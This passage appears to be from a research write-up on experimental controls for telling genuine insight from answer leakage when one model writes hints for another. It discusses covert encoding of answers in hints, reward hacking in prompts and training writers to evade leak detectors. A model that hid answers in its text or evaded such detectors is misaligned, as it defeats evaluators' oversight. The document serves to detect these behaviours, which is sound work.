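Because detectors miss so much, it is safer to measure the gain again on questions that can't have leaked. One approach is to write new questions that match the old test in style and difficulty, as in GSM1k, a 2024 set of school maths problems modelled on GSM8K. Some model families scored several points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models did about equally well on both.

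Another approach is to use questions published after the model was trained, as AIME 2025 was for the Qwen2.5 models. The questions have to be newer than the training of both the writer and the solver, so AIME 2025 no longer works if either model was trained in 2026.

A program can also generate unlimited variants of old questions by changing the numbers. Memorised answers don't help with these variants, although a memorised solution method may still work. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers, but stopped using code when they retold the questions with a different story. Changing both the numbers and the story is therefore a stricter test.

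The old and new tests have to be equally difficult, because a prefix may help more on easy questions than on hard ones. The solver's unaided accuracy is a poor measure of difficulty, since memorisation raises it on the old test. Success rates among people, or among models that show no sign of having memorised either test, are better measures.

### Comparing the gain on an old and a fresh test

Suppose a solver takes an old test and a fresh one of matched difficulty, attempting every question once with a prefix and once without it. The numbers are invented.

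| | Old test | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 300 |
| Right without the prefix | 250 (50%) | 138 (46%) |
| Right with the prefix | 330 (66%) | 153 (51%) |
| Right only with the prefix | 110 | 36 |
| Right only without the prefix | 30 | 21 |
| Gain (points) | 16 | 5 |
| Standard error (points) | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Both attempts use the same questions, so the sampling error depends on how many results changed. Let n be the number of questions, c the number that changed in either direction, and G the gain as a fraction. Then

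standard error = √[(c/n − G²) / n]

The standard error of the gain on the old test is √[(0.28 − 0.0256) / 500], or 0.023, which is 2.3 points. The gains differ by 11 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(2.3² + 2.5²), or 3.4 points. The 95% interval for the difference is about two standard errors each way, or roughly 4 to 18 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gain on the fresh test is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 10 points.

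If the fresh test had only 30 questions, like AIME, and the rates were the same, the interval for the difference would run from −5 to 27 points. The experiment then couldn't distinguish a large leak from no leak.

Even a clear difference may have another cause, such as a style of question that suits the prefix. A second solver that shows no sign of having memorised the old test can help check for this. Suppose it gains 6 points on the old test and 4 on the fresh one. Subtracting that 2-point difference from the first solver's 11 leaves 9 points specific to the first solver. But if the second solver's results are as noisy as the first's, the margin of error on those 9 points is also about 9. With 1,000 questions in each test, it would fall to about 6.

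This subtraction isolates the effect of the solver's memory, but it can hide the effect of the writer's. If the writer remembers the old answers and puts them in its prefixes, both solvers gain more on the old test, and the subtraction cancels the extra gain. So when the second solver also gains much more on the old test, the experimenter should search the prefixes for answers before attributing the difference to the style of the questions.

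## Controls that show what in the text does the work

An experimenter who compares an old test with a fresh one is changing the questions. They can also keep the questions, solver and grader the same and change one thing about the prefix or about what its writer knew. How the gain changes helps identify its cause.

### What the writer knows

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, varied how much a teacher model knows. A student model gets up to ten attempts at a problem, and the teacher comments on each wrong attempt. The researchers told the teacher to point out the most important mistake without revealing the answer. They didn't train the teachers on the students' success, so nothing rewarded leaking the answer.

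Four Gemma 4 models served as teacher and student in every combination. The teacher received either no reference, the final answer, or the full solution. The table gives the percentage of problems that students had solved by each attempt, averaged over the ten attempts.

| Task | No reference | Final answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguini (puzzles about unfamiliar languages) | 15.1 | 33.1 | Not tested |
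| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | 42.8 | 47.5 | 47.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 30.3 | 32.8 | Not tested |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 54.7 | Not tested | 55.6 |

Giving teachers the answer made a large difference only on Linguini, where the share of puzzles solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. On the maths problems, the full solution helped no more than the answer alone. Perhaps the teachers could reconstruct the reasoning from the answer, or perhaps they hardly used the solution.

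Cupiał and colleagues also checked for leaks on Linguini and Omni-MATH, with one student and all the teachers. They gave a model judge the solution, the student's attempt and the teacher's message, and had it flag any message that leaked something that trivially helped. It flagged no more than 5% of messages for any teacher, and fewer when the teacher had no reference.

Even a 5% leak rate per message adds up, because a student that keeps failing gets nine messages. If leaks occur independently, 37% of such conversations contain at least one. Leaks could therefore account for a good part of the 27-point gain on Linguini. Their real contribution is probably smaller, because 5% is the highest rate for any teacher and leaks may cluster in a few conversations.

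The judge's standard also matters. In the researchers' published sample conversation about a grid puzzle, the teacher lists the exact rotation for each of the four arms of a cross, and the student only has to carry them out. The no-handover gate that Macina and colleagues used would reject the teacher's message.

Some of the improvement occurs without feedback. On Omni-MATH, students gained 20.7 points over ten attempts when told only to revise their solution, 24.7 with feedback they wrote themselves, and 36.9 with the best teacher for each student. Trying again accounts for more than half of the largest gain, which is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best teacher after seeing the results. A retry baseline also has to match the feedback runs in every other respect. On the grid puzzles, Gemma 4 31B got 10.5% right on its first attempt in the baseline and 53.3% in the run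 with its own feedback, even though it had not yet received any feedback in either run.

### Giving the writer a false answer

A more direct test for leaks is to give the writer a wrong answer and see whether the solver adopts it. For the problem about the divisors of 2025, the hint "subtract 1,788 from the number whose divisors the question is about" passes RLAD's check and still works when reworded. But if a writer that encodes the answer this way received 301 instead of the correct 237, it would write "subtract 1,724", and the solver would answer 301. A writer that explains how to use exponents would produce much the same hint whichever answer it received.

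The quantity to measure is

share of solvers' answers that match the false answer with the prefix − the same share without it

The false answers should be plausible numbers that the solver almost never gives on its own. This control catches leaks and codes of any form, as long as they depend on the answer the writer received and the solver acts on them.

If the solver adopts the false answer, the writer may simply have argued for it convincingly, so the result doesn't prove that the text contained a code. If the solver still answers correctly, the writer may have solved the problem itself or memorised the answer, then passed on the true answer instead of the false one, which would look like insight. Using questions that the writer can't answer by itself avoids this second problem.

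A false-answer test also needs a condition without any prefix, because comparing true and false help can't show whether the true help improved accuracy or the false help reduced it. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) tested hints on questions about pictures. Some hints correctly restated the roles in the question, and others swapped them. A Qwen3 model was 4.95 points more accurate with the correct hints than with the swapped ones. Compared with no hint, however, the correct hints lowered its accuracy by 0.72 points and the swapped ones by 5.66, so the difference came from the harm done by the swapped hints.

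### Exchanging prefixes between questions

Another possible control is to give the solver a prefix that the same writer wrote for a different question of the same type. The advice to draw a line parallel to one leg works for both of the earlier trapezoids, but "just above 25" would mislead a solver on the trapezoid whose diagonal is 20.

The experimenter should match questions by the technique they require and make sure their answers differ. With four-option questions and random pairing, a quarter of the exchanged prefixes would still point to the right letter. Counting how often the solver gives the other question's answer is also useful, since such answers are direct evidence of a leak.

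If texts are swapped between questions and the gain remains, it doesn't depend on the answer. A gain that disappears is harder to interpret, because a genuine idea may suit only one question. Swapping can't test a shared prompt, which is the same for every question.

Every question needs to appear in every condition. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared a model's attempts with and without a hint to itself. Across all problems, the attempts with hints scored higher, but mainly because hints were more common on problems of medium difficulty. On the 45 problems that had both kinds of attempt, the attempts with hints scored only slightly higher.

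### Irrelevant text of the same length

Any added text may change how a solver responds, so researchers sometimes replace the text they are testing with a placebo of equal length. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) did this for "skills", files of instructions for AI agents. For a skill that taught a news agency's style rules, the placebo gave general advice on news writing but contained none of the graded rules.

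The placebo still had an effect. With it, a Nemotron model used the form one rule required in 15 of 43 news briefs, and the form a rule about money required in 11 of 42. Without it, each form appeared once. The general advice about journalism had apparently elicited a style the model had already learned. The study concludes that a placebo meant to have no effect must come from an unrelated activity, while one from the same activity tests whether the specific rules add anything to general advice.

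Unrelated text and general advice are both useful controls for judging a prefix. If unrelated text produces the whole gain, the content of the prefix can't be responsible. If general advice produces it, the cause is probably steering. One unrelated text isn't enough, because some meaningless texts, such as the "Lorem ipsum" paragraph, raise a score and others don't.

The length of the solver's answer needs a control too. Tests usually limit the number of tokens, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates the two parts of a score:

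score = share of answers finished × accuracy of the finished answers

Yang compared 20 models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often the models finished accounted for 82% of the change in score. On problems where training had helped by getting models to finish within 4,000 tokens, the starting models rose from 44% to 80% when given 64,000 tokens, passing the trained models.

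A prefix that makes a solver write less could produce the same kind of gain. Suppose that without the prefix the solver finishes 40% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 20%. With the prefix, it finishes all of them and gets 60% right. The score rises by 40 points, although accuracy among finished answers rises by only 10. Repeating the test with a much higher length limit shows how much of the gain remains.

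### Deleting one segment at a time

If a prefix has several sentences, the experimenter can remove each in turn and record how far the score falls. Replacing a sentence with neutral text of the same length, instead of removing it, keeps the other sentences in the same position.

Experiments described earlier used a form of this control. Olmo-3-7B scored almost as well on MATH-500 without the "Okay" in its two-token opening, so that word added little. When Biddulph and Carroll had the passages that suppressed self-criticism edited out of the Word Chain prompts, hacking fell by nearly half, which links those passages to the hack.

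The losses from deleting each sentence individually needn't add up to the prefix's total gain. If a prefix states the answer twice, deleting either statement changes nothing. If two sentences help only in combination, deleting either one removes the whole effect, and the losses add up to twice the gain. Testing each sentence on its own, as well as deleting it from the prefix, reveals both cases.

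Chance also tends to inflate the largest of many measured losses. Suppose a model scores 60% on 100 questions with a ten-sentence prefix, and none of the sentences affects its accuracy. If the scores vary independently, the largest drop from deleting a sentence will still average seven or eight points. The experimenter should therefore test the suspicious sentence again on other questions.

### Recognising insight by reading

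These controls require many extra runs, most of which would be unnecessary if a judge could recognise insight by reading the text. Reading catches obvious leaks, but even the people who built a system can misjudge its output. Xia and colleagues, for example, presented their system's hint "just above 25" as conceptual guidance.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a related kind of judgment, the ability to tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

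The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher on 60% of the pairs, and the lowest-scoring model on about 41%. The margin of error for each model is about ten points, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77% of the pairs, based on scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

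Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals responded to the same question. Baig and colleagues found that on same-question pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, even though they were told not to. Removing the question improved accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Reversing the order of two proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. A model judging hints might also give too much weight to how well a hint fits the question, and so favour a leak, which fits it very closely.

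People also found the task hard, and researchers agreed with their colleagues only 53% of the time before discussion. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More effort might improve both the researchers' results and Fable 5's.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose and rank 415 experiments based on seven papers. Their top-ranked choices matched those of three model auditors more often than random picks would. But the ranking wasn't clearly better than taking whichever experiment the model had written first.

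Evidence on hints is thinner. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) extracted keywords from hints written by small models and found almost the same ones whether or not the solver then answered correctly. But keywords such as "basketball player" describe a problem's subject, so this method could hardly have shown whether a hint's reasoning was sound.

### A gain of forty points

In this invented case, a solver scores 20% on a set of maths problems without a prefix and 60% with one. The writer of the prefix sees the answers. The experimenter then runs the controls on the same problems.

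| What the solver reads | Correct answers | Answers matching a planted or exchanged answer |
|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 20% | 0% |
| The writer's prefix | 60% | Not applicable |
| Unrelated text of equal length | 21% | Not applicable |
| General maths advice of equal length | 28% | Not applicable |
| The prefix for another problem of the same type | 35% | 25% |
| A prefix from the writer with a false answer | 35% | 25% |
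| The same false-answer prefix, reworded | 36% | 23% |

The solver adopted the false answer in a quarter of cases, so about a quarter of the prefixes probably convey the answer. The score drops from 60% to 35% when the writer has a false answer, but this 25-point drop overstates how many of the 40 points come from leaks, because a false leak also makes the solver miss problems it might otherwise have got right.

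Let q be the share of prefixes that convey an answer, and m the solver's accuracy with the others. If the solver always adopts a conveyed answer, then

score with true answers = q + (1 − q) × m

score with false answers = (1 − q) × m

With q = 0.25, the second line gives m = 0.35/0.75, or about 47%, which is what the solver would have scored without any leaks. The first line then gives 60%, as observed, so the leaks add 13 points and the rest of the help adds 27. General advice explains about 8 of those 27, which leaves 19 for something more specific.

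This calculation assumes that leaks are equally common on easy and hard problems, and that a false answer doesn't change the writer's other hints. A writer that leaks mainly on the hardest problems would gain more than 13 points from leaking.

Rewording reduced the adoption of false answers only from 25% to 23%, so most of the leaks must be in the meaning of the text. A person reading the prefixes that led to false answers would probably find the leaks. The remaining 19 points could come from insight, a more specific kind of steering, or a quirk of this solver.

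### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how each control, including rewording and solver swaps, should affect the gain when only one explanation applies. It omits regrading because a more accurate grader should leave all five kinds of gain in place.

| Control | Insight | Steering | Leak | Encoding | Solver quirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer has no answer | Kept if it knows the method | Kept | Lost unless it can solve the problem | Lost unless it can solve the problem | Kept |
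| Writer has a false answer | Mostly kept | Kept | Solver gives the false answer | Solver gives the false answer | Kept |
| Prefix from another question | Kept if the method applies | Kept | Lost | Lost | Usually kept |
| Unrelated text of equal length | Lost | Sometimes kept | Lost | Lost | Sometimes kept |
| One segment deleted | Falls with the key idea | Falls with the instruction or opening | Falls with the answer, unless repeated | Falls with the marker | Falls with the odd wording |
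| Rewording | Kept | Instructions kept, fixed openings lost | Kept | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |
| Another solver | Kept | Often kept | Kept | Lost if the code is private | Lost unless the solvers share it |

Telling steering from solver quirks requires changing the solver, though solvers with similar training data may respond in the same way. Rewording doesn't distinguish a leak from encoding through the choice of facts, because it preserves both. Exchanging prefixes between problems doesn't distinguish a leak from an idea that suits only one problem, but such an idea shouldn't make the solver adopt a false answer.

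Insight and steering are the hardest pair to separate, since both survive most of the controls. The natural test is whether the prefix lets the solver answer questions that it can't answer unaided. Yang's results show that eight unaided attempts can be too few to establish this. In one check, a trained model solved 121 physics problems that its starting model had failed in all eight attempts. With 56 more attempts, the starting model solved 87 of them. For another 22, the difference disappeared when Yang regenerated the answers. Nine more differed only in the form of the answer, and three reflected a real difference in physics.

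Yang also counted the reverse cases. Across 18 pairs of models, the trained models solved 128 problems that their starting models had failed eight times, while the starting models solved 153 that the trained models had failed eight times. An experimenter testing a prefix should likewise subtract the number of questions that the solver answers only without the prefix from the number that it answers only with it. Even a question that the solver fails 64 times unaided may only require an opening that it rarely writes, so the experimenter still needs to test whether the solver can handle a related problem once the prefix is removed.

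### Measuring a detector's own errors

Any leak detector, whether a judge or one of these controls, makes mistakes, which an experimenter can measure by training some writers to leak and others to teach. The teaching writers never see the answers and are rewarded for how well the solver does on a second problem, which it attempts without the prefix. The leaking writers receive the answers and must pass them on, some in plain words, some through arithmetic, and others through an opening word or a choice of facts.

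The two groups of writers should start from the same model, write about the same questions at similar length, and produce similar gains. Otherwise a detector could tell them apart by length or usefulness alone. The experimenter must also label each prefix separately, because a writer trained to leak may not leak every time, and a teaching writer may give away an answer it worked out.

Let s be the share of leaking prefixes that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless ones. If a new writer leaks in a share π of its prefixes, the detector will flag

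r = s × π + f × (1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the detector flags 80% of leaking prefixes (s) and 5% of harmless ones (f). If it flags 14% of a new writer's prefixes, then about 12% of that writer's prefixes leak, and roughly three in ten of the flagged prefixes are harmless. The same correction applies to the audit by Cupiał and colleagues, whose judge has no published error rates. If that judge catches half of all leaks and never flags a harmless message, then 10% of messages leak when it flags 5%.

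These rates hold only for leaks like those in the test. Ten thousand prefixes from one writer that encodes answers in its opening words cover only one kind of code. The experimenter should therefore keep at least one kind of leaking writer out of the detector's development and report results for each kind separately. A final test should train a leaking writer against the detector, with a penalty for every flagged prefix, because using the detector in a reward creates the same pressure to evade it. A detector that catches 80% of leaks before this training may catch far fewer after it.
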